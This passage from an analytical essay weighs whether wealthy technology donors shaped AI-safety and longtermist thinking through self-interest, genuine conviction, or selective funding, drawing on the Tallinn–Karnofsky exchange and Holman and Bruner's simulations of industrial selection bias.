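Loi and colleagues conclude that longtermism and effective altruism receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley, which is another claim about selection. They cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research and a fellowship through which it placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellowship shows that Open Philanthropy had access, but Loi and colleagues name no position that Heinrich changed.

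Loi and colleagues are more persuasive about a risk that longtermists neglect. Human rights violations could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against threats to survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI with the wrong goals, yet longtermists give it far less attention. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival ought to be interested in both. The neglect might reflect what donors find comfortable, or just a preference for risks that are easier to model. Loi and colleagues accept that establishing such a bias would take empirical research.

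Their argument about profits leaves out the cost of regulation. People who fear extinction ask governments to limit AI development, and limits would hurt investors long before any catastrophe. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration opposes regulation partly because it fears a slowdown could bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. AlgorithmWatch also misjudged the politics. In September 2025 it described longtermism and effective altruism as well aligned with the current US administration, but two months later the president's AI adviser was attacking them.

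### The opposite accusation

That adviser, David Sacks, used the name "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the network that Weiss-Blatt traces to a few donors. He claimed that effective altruist billionaires had spent "propaganda money" on a global publicity campaign about godlike machines. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the "inflated ecosystem" of hundreds of organisations is a top-down movement without grassroots support.

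Weiss-Blatt argues that donors selected a fringe view and enlarged it, paying for so many institutes, fellowships and campaigns that it came to look like a broad body of opinion. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) applies this argument to a documentary that gave Yudkowsky, whom it describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction, equal standing with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The complaint has some force against Yudkowsky, who spent years at an institute that depended on donations, but much less against Hinton and Bengio, who were eminent in AI long before they began warning about its risks.

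Her map has a further weakness. As Adelstein pointed out to Roytburg, organisations can share donors and vocabulary without coordinating. A map of malaria charities would also lead back to a few large funders, but that would not show that the funders had invented the problem.

Sacks went further and claimed that the money changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China said AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's donations. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that American opinion shifted after the money arrived, and that it shifted most among people the funded campaigns had reached.

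Open Philanthropy replied that technology and science had greatly improved human lives and that AI could speed up both research and economic growth. It also said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of the risks. The reply fairly answered the charge that Open Philanthropy was hostile to technology, but it did not address how far the organization's money had shaped the public debate.

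Adelstein answered that more directly, saying that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. That was a good reply in November 2025, but it has weakened since. According to Forlini, a *Politico* poll had found by September 2026 that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

The Department of War also attacked the movement, posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in the middle of that month. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of using sanctimonious rhetoric to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has called its ideology dangerous. Forlini describes this as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation, and finds that the anxiety seems to have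 grown since the campaign began. Sacks could blame the donors for that growth, since their spending was also rising quickly, but Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were issuing loud warnings that September too, and both could get attention without grants.

### The accusers' own money

Sacks has financial interests of his own through his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He was also an early executive at PayPal, which Thiel co-founded. The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley Sacks Washington* (2025) quotes a description of him as shaping policy for Silicon Valley while working there as an investor. He disputed a *New York Times* report on his conflicts of interest, and Andreessen was among those who defended him, according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley Ghouls Melt Down Over Report on David Sacks' Business Conflicts*. Sacks has since left the White House post and launched an AI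 super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

AI investors also pay for much of the wider campaign against "doomers". Leading the Future, another super PAC, raised $125 million in a year. Its contributors include Andreessen's investment firm, the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity. Pixel Envy connects the super PAC to Build American AI, an advocacy group whose director supplied quotes for the *New York Post*'s story about the donors' billions. Marketing agencies working for the group have offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Obsolete reports that investigators have linked the group to two social media accounts posing as opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer".

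The Bull Moose Project, which produced the figures in the *Post*'s story, has financial ties to the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. Trump gave the institute $1 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group set up to oppose Leading the Future. Both camps are spending heavily on the debate and accuse each other of buying it.

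The academic critics have much less money at stake, but they too have motives in Kunda's broad sense. Gebru said in 2023 that the movement was in effect preventing her from doing her job. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, which compete with extinction risk for attention and grants. These motives don't make the critics wrong. Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in the answer, so having one can't be enough to discredit someone.

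### Promoting AI or strangling it

Gebru, Torres and Crary accuse the donors of helping AI companies race ahead, while Sacks accuses them of holding the companies back. These are often the same donors. Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried appear on both Gebru and Torres's list of billionaires and Weiss-Blatt's. If one critic can see funding for AI safety as self-serving because it promotes AI, and another can see it as sinister because it obstructs AI, then the funding alone is weak evidence of a donor's motive.

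Both accusations could still be true of different people, because technology billionaires do not share a single interest in AI policy. Andreessen, for example, is on Gebru and Torres's list, yet his firm funds the campaign against the "doomers".

Both accounts could also describe the effects of one donor's giving. Open Philanthropy funded alignment research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may help them build products that people trust, and also funded organisations that want tighter rules. A cynic could call this playing both sides, but someone who sincerely believed that AI would be enormously valuable and might be catastrophic would spend money in much the same way. Open Philanthropy professed roughly this belief in its reply to Sacks.

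Another way to reconcile the accusations does require self-interest. A donor with a stake in one AI company might want that company to flourish and its rivals to face heavy regulation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an accusation that the safety movement promotes rules that will favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn invested early. Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond. Anthropic has said that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

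Musk's conduct fits this pattern best. In 2023 he both signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and founded his own AI company, xAI. Gebru thinks he predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company.

The pattern fits Moskovitz and Tallinn less well. Tallinn co-founded the institute behind the letter, which asked every AI laboratory, and therefore Anthropic, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Moskovitz's foundation is the largest named donor to MIRI, whose founder wants AI research halted altogether. A defender of the charge could answer that neither demand was likely to become law, so the donors put little of their investment at risk by supporting the people who made them.

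## The case that the ideas won over the donors

Defenders of the donors accept most of the critics' facts but argue that the causation ran the other way. They say a few thinkers concluded that AI could be dangerous, or that the far future mattered enormously, before anyone paid them much to say so. Those thinkers then persuaded some rich people, who funded more of the work. The order of events is consistent with this account, at least for the worry about AI, but whether it is true depends on how each donor came to the cause.

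### Thiel and Tallinn

Thiel explained his giving in an interview at the Singularity Summit in September 2007, less than two years after his first gift to MIRI. In the interview, which Reason printed as *Technology Is at the Center*, he called MIRI a group of really smart people working on an important problem. He said he looked for work that would benefit everyone but that no market would pay for, often with a horizon of 20 to 40 years. Companies could not wait that long, he said, and governments and universities avoided ideas that were too unconventional, so such causes were probably "systematically underfunded".

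He said little about danger. He wanted technology to take a good course, but he rejected the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up the riskiest technologies, because he thought worse people would then develop them. He preferred to "hit the accelerator really hard". Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) reports that in a talk at the same summit he argued that the only real choice was to bet that the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, would be a wild success. That is sensible advice for an investor, since nobody can collect on a bet that humanity is doomed, but it isn't evidence of how likely doom is. The New Atlantis reports that on a panel in 2009 he said that once he found out about the singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

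The prospect of powerful AI seems to have attracted Thiel more than Yudkowsky's warning did. This is close to what the adoption claim predicts, that a donor will use the convenient parts of an idea and neglect the inconvenient ones. But MIRI did not ask him for much caution. In its appeal for a $400,000 matching challenge that he funded in 2007, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, MIRI mentioned both "the opportunity and the risk", and its official mission was still to develop a safe AI itself.

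How Tallinn came to these ideas is better documented. *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 Popular Science profile, reports that in 2007 he had cashed in his Skype shares and was looking for something to do when he came across Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's thousand or more articles in chronological order and spent most of a year reading them. Then he emailed Yudkowsky, talked to him for four hours at a Panera Bread in California, and wrote MIRI a cheque for $5,000.

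Tallinn may also have looked for reasons not to believe it. According to notes from a February 2011 meeting (Karnofsky 2011), MIRI's staff said that he had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none. Someone who only wanted a flattering idea to be true would be unlikely to do that. But the story comes from people who were glad of his money, and a few days of conversations in the Bay Area cover a narrow range of opinion.

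Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone call followed by six weeks of emails, shows Tallinn's reasoning more closely. He put the chance of humanity dying in an AI disaster "in double digits". He compared the situation to having a terminal disease, where a person looks for a cure even if it is too early to search efficiently. He admitted that he knew little about MIRI's research and valued the organization mainly for pointing out the problem. As a lifelong programmer, he vouched for the intelligence of its staff.

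Karnofsky objected that most software advises people and lets them act. He imagined an extremely capable AI that worked like Google Maps, which suggests a route but does not drive the car. If something like that arrived first, or if narrower AI tools overtook MIRI's researchers, their work would be useless. Tallinn answered that anyone could connect such a system to a program that carried out its plans, and that developers would be tempted to use it to build its successor. He gave Karnofsky's scenario less than a 10% chance because it required so many separate things to be true, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the phone call and was also doubtful, suspecting that MIRI's concepts were too vague to apply to whatever actually happened.

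Tallinn was harder on Karnofsky's assumptions than on MIRI's. Karnofsky had pointed out on the phone that MIRI's work would matter only if several assumptions held, including that the dangerous AI would rewrite its own code. This uneven scrutiny could be a sign that Tallinn wanted MIRI to be right, but he had a respectable reason for it. If extinction is at stake, a modest chance that the research will help may be enough to justify it, whereas dismissing it requires near certainty. His forecast has also held up well, even if wishful thinking helped to convince him. In April 2026 he could tell the physicist Steve Hsu that companies were using AI coding agents to build the infrastructure for training the next generation of AI.

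### Moskovitz, Tuna and Bankman-Fried

Moskovitz and Tuna relied on advisers who had criticised MIRI in public. GiveWell became Good Ventures' partner in 2012 (Carmichael, 2023, *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*). In May of that year Karnofsky (2012) published his objections to MIRI, whose executive director had read a draft and agreed that they were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered. But in February 2011, before Good Ventures existed, Karnofsky had told MIRI's staff that he agreed AI was an existential risk, though he doubted that their work would help. He also rejected the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify funding them. Open Philanthropy later listed those talks, his exchange with Tallinn and the 2012 critique among the sources of its understanding of AI risk. The couple's adviser therefore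 believed in the danger before he had their money to spend, which makes it unlikely that their interests gave him the idea, though it does not explain why they found his judgement congenial.

Bankman-Fried held his moral views well before he had a fortune. According to EA Forum's entry on him, his parents, both law professors at Stanford, introduced him early to moral philosophy. They were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. In his third year studying physics at MIT, he was considering a job with an organisation working on farmed animal welfare. MacAskill recalls, in an interview transcribed in Swell AI's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, that Bankman-Fried had been active on an online forum about utilitarian philosophy. Over lunch in 2012, MacAskill suggested "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Bankman-Fried accepted the argument,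 and according to Fortune (2022) he claimed to have given away about half his salary from his first job, at the trading firm Jane Street. The money went to animal welfare groups and to building up effective altruism.

This is the clearest case of a donor encountering the argument before he had the money. Still, earning to give is an attractive idea for an ambitious student who is good at mathematics, because it implies that getting rich may be the best thing he can do for animals. The story also has little to do with AI. It explains why he wanted money to give away, but not why the fund he opened ten years later prioritized the far future.

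### Why the first patrons were bound to be unusual

One can extend Thiel's remark about underfunding into a general defence of the donors. If companies, governments and universities will not fund a cause, its first backer has to be someone with private money and unconventional tastes. This is true of both sound and foolish causes, so the fact that the early patrons were odd is no reason to doubt the warning about AI. MIRI's finances fit this account. In early 2011 it was spending about $500,000 a year, and its staff said that Thiel alone had given $250,000 over the previous year.

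The defence works equally well for bad ideas. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* describes an event where Thiel promoted eight groups to other rich donors. One wanted to reverse ageing, and another hoped to establish ocean cities as independent countries. Supporters of either could have said that their cause was neglected and needed an unusual patron.

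Ordinary funders may also have good reasons for staying away. Karnofsky told MIRI's staff in 2011 that people who ought to know more than he did about the subject mostly ignored their arguments or disagreed with them. The neglect was therefore a mild reason to doubt MIRI at the time. It is a weaker reason now that Hinton, Bengio and other leading AI scientists have given similar warnings.

MIRI may not have been short of money either. Its staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more funding, though a project to build a safe AI might eventually cost several million dollars a year. Tallinn, already a donor, agreed that MIRI seemed to have enough for its current work. He asked how more money could expand the search for answers, which suggests that the cause lacked people and workable projects as well as donors.

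The biggest gap in the defence is that it explains why the patrons would be rich and unconventional, but not why they would come from technology. People who made fortunes in oil or property can also afford eccentric causes. Tallinn offered part of an explanation when Edge, a website that publishes conversations with scientists, interviewed him in about 2015. He said he had looked for the area where he could make the most difference. He thought he could do little about inequality or global warming, but he could lend his reputation to the arguments about existential risk. That reputation came from software, so it would have carried particular weight in a debate about computers. By this reasoning, technology donors would tend to choose technological causes even if they had no wish to feel important.

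Thiel's rule explains less. Markets also fail to pay for the health care of very poor people, so he could have looked for causes that markets don't fund and chosen malaria. His taste for radical technology must have influenced his choice. At the event Xconomy describes, he praised technologies that make the best things in the world "qualitatively and dramatically better".

### How far to trust the donors' accounts

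A donor who had fooled himself would give much the same account as one who had weighed the arguments fairly, because he would not see his own bias, an effect Kunda calls the "illusion of objectivity". So a donor's sincere statement that he read the arguments and could not fault them is weak evidence about his motives, though it is better evidence that he didn't simply invent a philosophical excuse.

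Tallinn's account also depends on his memory. He told Edge that he found Yudkowsky's writings during a lawsuit over Skype in 2009. Popular Science dates the discovery to 2007, and he told Hsu that it was 2007 or 2008. The discrepancy is innocent enough, and in every version he read the essays before he gave any money. But if he misremembers the year, he may also misremember how hard he tried to prove Yudkowsky wrong.

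The 2011 emails deserve more trust because Tallinn wrote them at the time, about ten years before he could have invested in Anthropic. But Karnofsky mentioned early on that they would publish the exchange, and MIRI stood to gain if Tallinn made a good case.

Bankman-Fried's history shows that a donor's public account may reveal little about his motives. Before FTX collapsed, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill had set up. In his introduction, Wiblin told listeners that Bankman-Fried had gone into business mainly to make money for charity, and he recommended the Future Fund's website. After the collapse, Fortune (2022) quoted Moskovitz's view that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him "a convenient rationalization". Moskovitz knew the movement's ideas well but could not say which. Greenberg's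 (2024) interview with MacAskill, *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, also covered whether Bankman-Fried had ever really believed in the movement's principles.

Tallinn told Hsu that some people who dismiss AI risk may have financial reasons, and cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to explain something to a person whose job depends on not understanding it. He also said that the heads of AI companies may acknowledge the risk because they believe in it, as he thinks many do, or because doing so helps them recruit talented people who are worried about it. Critics could apply the same reasoning to Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round.

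### Why people who build technology are easier to persuade

A sound argument may persuade someone sooner because he likes its conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's second question is therefore the right one to ask about the donors: would they have found the reasons good enough if they had not liked the conclusion? This is hard to answer for technology founders because their experience could have made the argument seem plausible even if they had not wanted to believe it.

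Tallinn spent a decade developing computer games, and has described his life as surfing Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He then worked on Kazaa, a file-sharing service that a colleague claimed was carrying 60% of the world's internet traffic. He told Hsu that within days of Skype's launch he was drawing a chart to see how many months its growth could continue before it ran out of people on the planet. Anyone with that history would find it easy to imagine software growing out of control.

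Thiel had similar reasons to expect a lot from a small group of programmers. He saw PayPal grow from four people to 900, and believed that technologies like it had helped weaken the nation-state. His $500,000 investment in Facebook earned him roughly $1 billion, according to Axios. Making about 2,000 times his money on one long shot may have made him unusually willing to fund another.

These experiences are evidence about what technology can do, but they are a biased sample. Founders whose companies fail rarely become major philanthropists, so the donors come from the small minority who have seen software change the world. They could overestimate how often that happens even if they aren't vain.

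Programmers also find the argument easier to follow. Tallinn told Edge that he sometimes asks people whether they can program before he discusses AI with them, because he has to use metaphors with those who can't. Yudkowsky's writing suited readers who could. "Staring into the Singularity" combined computer code and quantum physics with quotations from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. Timelines adds that several of MIRI's larger donors first encountered MIRI through his Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began publishing in 2010. The defenders' account would predict this, though his writing appealed to a particular kind of person.

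Flattery probably helped too. Yudkowsky's argument implies that programmers' work is decisive for the whole species, and that a rich programmer can help save it. But it also implies that this work might kill everyone, and many technologists have resisted that idea. Tallinn said in 2011 that the AI developers he talked to were often unaware of the problem. He told Hsu that some people, including good friends of his, had built a brand on dismissing it. If flattery were enough, Yudkowsky would have had an easier time with the industry. The hopeful half of his message is more flattering than the warning, and Thiel stressed that half in 2007.

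The donors also helped persuade one another and the people around them. When Karnofsky asked for evidence of MIRI's credibility in 2011, its staff named Thiel and Tallinn as probably their two biggest endorsements. Karnofsky replied that talking to Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. Tallinn later deliberately used his standing to make the subject respectable, giving talks and co-founding research centres. He told Popular Science that the other dangers studied at his Cambridge centre, such as climate change and nuclear war, were "really just gateway drugs" to concern about AI. Later supporters were therefore responding partly to the wealth and reputation of earlier ones, so a long list of impressive backers is weaker evidence for the idea than if each had judged the arguments independently.

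## The case that funding chose among ideas already held

Donors can change what a field believes by choosing whom to fund, even if everyone involved is sincere. The people they fund hire, teach and publish more than their rivals, and after some years most newcomers learn the subject from them. Critics and defenders disagree about why rich technologists came to believe in AI risk, but the answer may therefore matter less than either side supposes. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of selection most closely in medicine.

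### Honest researchers and a deadly drug

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) begins with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks start with an irregular heartbeat, so some cardiologists in the 1970s expected the drugs to save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs could make the irregularity worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were enthusiastic about the drugs, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

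Drug companies favoured Morganroth, so they funded him and arranged for him to chair a conference on how regulators should assess the drugs. They left the sceptics alone and paid for other people's work. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were judging the drugs by their effect on heartbeat. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. The drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

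Morganroth had favoured the same methods before the companies worked with him, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. They could honestly say that the money hadn't given them their views, because the companies had hired them for views they already held.

Holman and Bruner think three conditions are enough to produce this result: researchers use different methods, the field rewards the productive, and a funder can choose whom to support. A reader might still suspect that the money swayed people unconsciously. To exclude that, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it cannot:

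1. Twenty researchers choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing works 50% of the time and the drug works 45% of the time, but the researchers don't know this.
2. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option currently seems better to them. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with.
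3. Each researcher's method has its own bias. One person's method might make the drug appear to work 49% of the time, and another's 42%. The spread of these biases is the field's diversity.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves. The replacement copies the method of a remaining researcher, and the chance of copying any one of them is proportional to the number of trials that person runs.
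5. A company funds everyone whose method makes the drug look better than some threshold, such as 48%. The money pays for extra trials, 20 a round in some runs and 100 in others.

In this simulation, funding only increases the evidence that some researchers produce and their chance of training the next generation. It doesn't change anyone's judgement. Suppose one of the 20 researchers has left and the other 19 run 75 trials each. A newcomer has a 5% chance of copying any given one of them. If a company pays one of them for 100 more trials, the chance of copying that researcher rises to 11%.

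Even small amounts of funding made the researchers noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts made them less likely still. The company had no influence if all the researchers used the same method, because it then couldn't favour some methods over others. Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that rewarded the most productive researchers. This made the problem worse, because the researchers the company favoured were already more productive and so received a second grant. The public funder helped only if it ignored the work that the company had paid for.

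Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the simulated company is told how biased each scientist's method is, which no real funder can look up. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company starts without this information, funds people partly at random, and uses the results to decide whom to fund again. The company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead them to agree on the wrong answer. A second funder that chose scientists at random largely counteracted the company's influence, though agreement took longer and in some runs the scientists never agreed.

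Their objection is weaker when the funder is a philanthropist. A drug company has to guess which laboratory will produce results that help it, but a donor who cares about AI risk can read what a researcher has already written about it.

### How quickly the mix can change

A simpler example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 20 of them hold view A. Donors like view A, so the groups that hold it double in size each funding round, while the other groups stay the same size. After three rounds, 160 of the field's 240 researchers hold view A. Its share has risen from 20% to 67%, even though none of the original 100 researchers changed their mind or lost their job.

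Doubling is fast, but slower growth has the same effect if it goes on for long enough:

| Growth of view A's groups per round | Holders of view A after three rounds | Share | Rounds until a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 of 107 | 25% | 15 |
| 25% | 39 of 119 | 33% | 7 |
| 50% | 68 of 148 | 46% | 4 |
| 100% | 160 of 240 | 67% | 3 |
| 200% | 540 of 620 | 87% | 2 |

View A's share depends on how much faster its groups grow than the rest. If its groups double each round while the rest grow by 50%, its share rises from 20% to only 37% after three rounds. If all groups double each round, the field becomes eight times larger but view A stays at 20%, so funding has enlarged the field without selecting among views.

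How well the example fits depends heavily on whom one counts. Technology companies have spent far more on building AI than philanthropists have spent on work on its risks, so among AI researchers in general, those on safety grants may not have been the faster-growing group. The example fits small fields better, such as AI safety or the philosophy of the far future, where a few donors could pay for much of the growth.

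Some of the 140 newcomers will have held view A before anyone hired them, and others will have picked it up from their teachers. The second group did change their minds, or formed a view for the first time, in a place that a donor paid for. Over a generation, selection among teachers therefore influences students, even if no student ever thinks about the donor.

### What happened in AI safety

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, is the closest thing to a scholarly history of this funding. They report that Open Philanthropy funded training for young researchers, fellowships, conferences, the work of academics and independent researchers, and the launch of new organisations. In their view, this let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels at once.

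Much of that spending went on recruitment and training, where the simulation suggests that money has its most lasting effect. Grantmakers also had unusual freedom in choosing people. Universities offered no established courses or degrees in AI safety, and Campos and Schiff say that funders therefore often had to back people without the usual credentials. A funder with few outside signals has to rely on its own judgement, which its convictions are likely to influence.

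The best example of selection comes from inside the field. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute dominated it until about 2015. Their researchers thought that AI's abilities would probably leap forward at some point and that making it safe would be extremely hard. According to Campos and Schiff, power then moved to people such as Karnofsky, Amodei and Paul Christiano, who expected gradual progress and thought the problem easier to solve. Amodei and Christiano led OpenAI's safety team at different times. Karnofsky and Amodei had put their doubts about MIRI to Tallinn in 2011, years before Open Philanthropy made an AI grant. Views like theirs became more prominent after the money arrived, but they hadn't adopted those views to suit it.

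Selection is only one possible explanation. AI systems were improving quickly in those years, which gave researchers a good reason to prefer experiments on real systems to MIRI's more abstract work. Open Philanthropy also funded MIRI generously despite its reservations, so it did not support only its allies. Campos and Schiff report that people in the field still disagree about basic questions, with some seeing OpenAI and Anthropic as the most responsible AI companies and others blaming them for speeding up the danger. Critics have called AI safety a "near-monoculture", but Campos and Schiff attribute that partly to the culture around Yudkowsky's writings, which long predates Open Philanthropy.

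Selection can also distort surveys of expert opinion. The post *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI risk?* reports on interviews with 17 people. A commenter objected that most of them seemed to work for leading AI companies, for Open Philanthropy or for its close allies and grantees. Even if they all answered honestly, anyone who quoted the results as the opinion of "AI safety experts" would partly be reporting whom Open Philanthropy and the companies had chosen to employ.

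### How the community recruits

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, a technology researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, led four colleagues in studying how the field reproduces its ideas. They analysed online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, follow their career advice and take a job at an AI company, while still reading the community's papers. According to a project summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where Ahmed's co-authors worked, members have also spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the debate.

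Ahmed explained how the study began in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had noticed a tight-knit group at AI events, well placed but outside the mainstream. When Bankman-Fried's money arrived in 2022, she wanted to see what it would do for them. She found that some went to computer science professors, who used it to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester. They considered it an ordinary grant and did not look into the aims behind it.

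Those professors don't fit very well with the claim that funders chose among people who already held their ideas. If the professors had no commitment to those ideas, the FTX Future Fund was paying outsiders to work on its questions. The work might have influenced them later, or it might just have produced some useful computer science. Ahmed also met people who wore effective altruist merchandise and told her that they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. They had apparently joined for the social life, and money was only one of the reasons people stayed in the group.

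The study describes how selection could work, but it can't show how much difference the funding made. Ahmed and her colleagues studied one community in depth and did not compare it with similar ones. Physicists and development economists also recruit students, give career advice and read one another's papers, so it is hard to know whether AI safety is unusually closed or just new enough for outsiders to notice how it formed.

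Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the study appeared, told Hendrix that the damage goes beyond the growth of one side. He said effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views that money crowds out. Crowding out would make selection stronger, because the 80 in the worked example would shrink instead of staying level. This is plausible in congressional offices, which have room for a limited number of fellows, but less obvious in research, where a grant to one philosopher need not take funding from another.

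### Buying into philosophy

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts that most academics at first dismissed AI safety as "very fringe", so people who worried about AI built their own institutions outside universities. Later they built some inside universities too, including Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism who was also an affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, told New Humanist in 2024 that the effort was "very deliberate field building", with money going to research centres at Oxford, Cambridge, New York University, Berkeley, Austin and Harvard. He thinks it worked in philosophy because so few others were investing there.

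That explanation makes economic sense. A donor who wanted to change the balance of opinion in cancer research would have to outspend governments and drug companies. Philosophy needs no laboratories, and its specialisms are small. Ten new posts would make little difference in a specialism with 2,000 people, but in one with 20 they would make up a third of the new total. A centre also benefits from its university's prestige and can train doctoral students, so its influence can last long after the first grant.

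None of this required anyone at the centres to hide their doubts. Greaves and MacAskill could have fully believed their case for strong longtermism, and could have written it at another institute. But a philosopher with an equally good case for putting the present first had no comparable set of institutes to apply to. That philosopher could still get an ordinary university job, and most academic philosophers have never worked for a longtermist centre. So the centres are more likely to have changed how many people wrote about the far future than what philosophers as a whole believe about it.

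### Suspicion from inside the movement

Some effective altruists have applied a similar argument to themselves. Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argued that motivated reasoning does more harm when there is also a bias in who makes which arguments. People who find a cause unconvincing usually work on something else, which leaves its supporters to assess it, and they tend to find that it deserves support. This selection can happen without a donor, though a donor who hires the supporters can make it stronger.

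As evidence, Zhang said that effective altruist organisations had rarely if ever estimated the value of their own projects to be negative, as far as Zhang knew. Readers offered counterexamples. One recalled that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, had found that its early teaching achieved little and had dropped much of it.

An Open Philanthropy employee replied that, after investigating an AI project, they usually concluded it was nearly as likely to do harm as good. They therefore funded almost only "meta" work, such as creating knowledge and "talent pipelines". This is good evidence against simple wishful thinking. But talent pipelines determine who enters the field, so the employee's caution, though honest, led to the kind of spending that can most change the mix of views.

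In the discussion below the essay, Zhang said that its theory was stronger than its examples. Zhang thought there was strong evidence that effective altruists did some motivated reasoning, but only "some probability" that the problem was common. A year later, Zhang accepted the criticism that the essay treated effective altruists as a single group. A small core makes most of the important research and funding decisions, and few if any of the examples came from that core. The essay is therefore weak evidence about the people who chose where the large grants went.

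*Doing EA Better* was more directly about money. About ten anonymous effective altruists posted it in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. They argued that a few very rich donors and a small circle of grantmakers had too much power over the movement's priorities, and that its members were too alike to notice their shared mistakes. Among other things, they proposed awarding part of the funding by lottery after screening out the worst applications. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto reached a similar idea from their simulation later that year, and note that most real schemes for random funding also filter for quality first.

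### All funding selects

A defender of the donors can accept nearly everything above and still deny that anything went wrong, because every funder of research has to choose among ideas. A medical charity supports the scientists whose ideas look most promising, those scientists train students, and the less promising ideas fade. If the charity has chosen well, its money has improved the field. One would expect view A's share to grow whether donors had bought the field's opinion or view A was right and good judges of research had noticed.

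The simulations cannot settle this, because both assume that the industry's favoured answer is wrong. If Holman and Bruner had modelled a drug that was better than no treatment, the same selfish company should have helped the researchers find the truth sooner. Selection speeds up the spread of whatever answer the funder prefers, so whether it helps researchers find the truth depends on whether that answer is correct.

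The starting point was not neutral either. If academics once dismissed AI risk as fringe, hiring committees and public funders had presumably been selecting against it for years, so the original 20 in 100 could have been too few. The donors may therefore have been correcting a bias rather than introducing one, and nobody could tell which from the percentages alone.

So critics need evidence that the funders selected for something other than merit. The most direct test would be to have disinterested outside reviewers score the quality of every application a funder received in a given year, without knowing which had won. If sceptical proposals needed higher scores to get the same money, the funder was rewarding agreement. A funder could also award some grants by lottery. If the lottery's winners did work as good as the chosen grantees' and reached more varied conclusions, the usual selection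 was narrowing opinion without improving quality. A third test would compare the accuracy of old AI forecasts by people who won grants with that of forecasts by people who were turned down.

People who think AI risk is nonsense seldom apply for money to study it, so even a fair funder would receive applications mostly from believers. Philosophy of religion similarly attracts far more theists than the rest of philosophy does. A fair test of whether funders favour believers would have to include sceptics who didn't apply because they thought they had no chance, and those people are hard to find.

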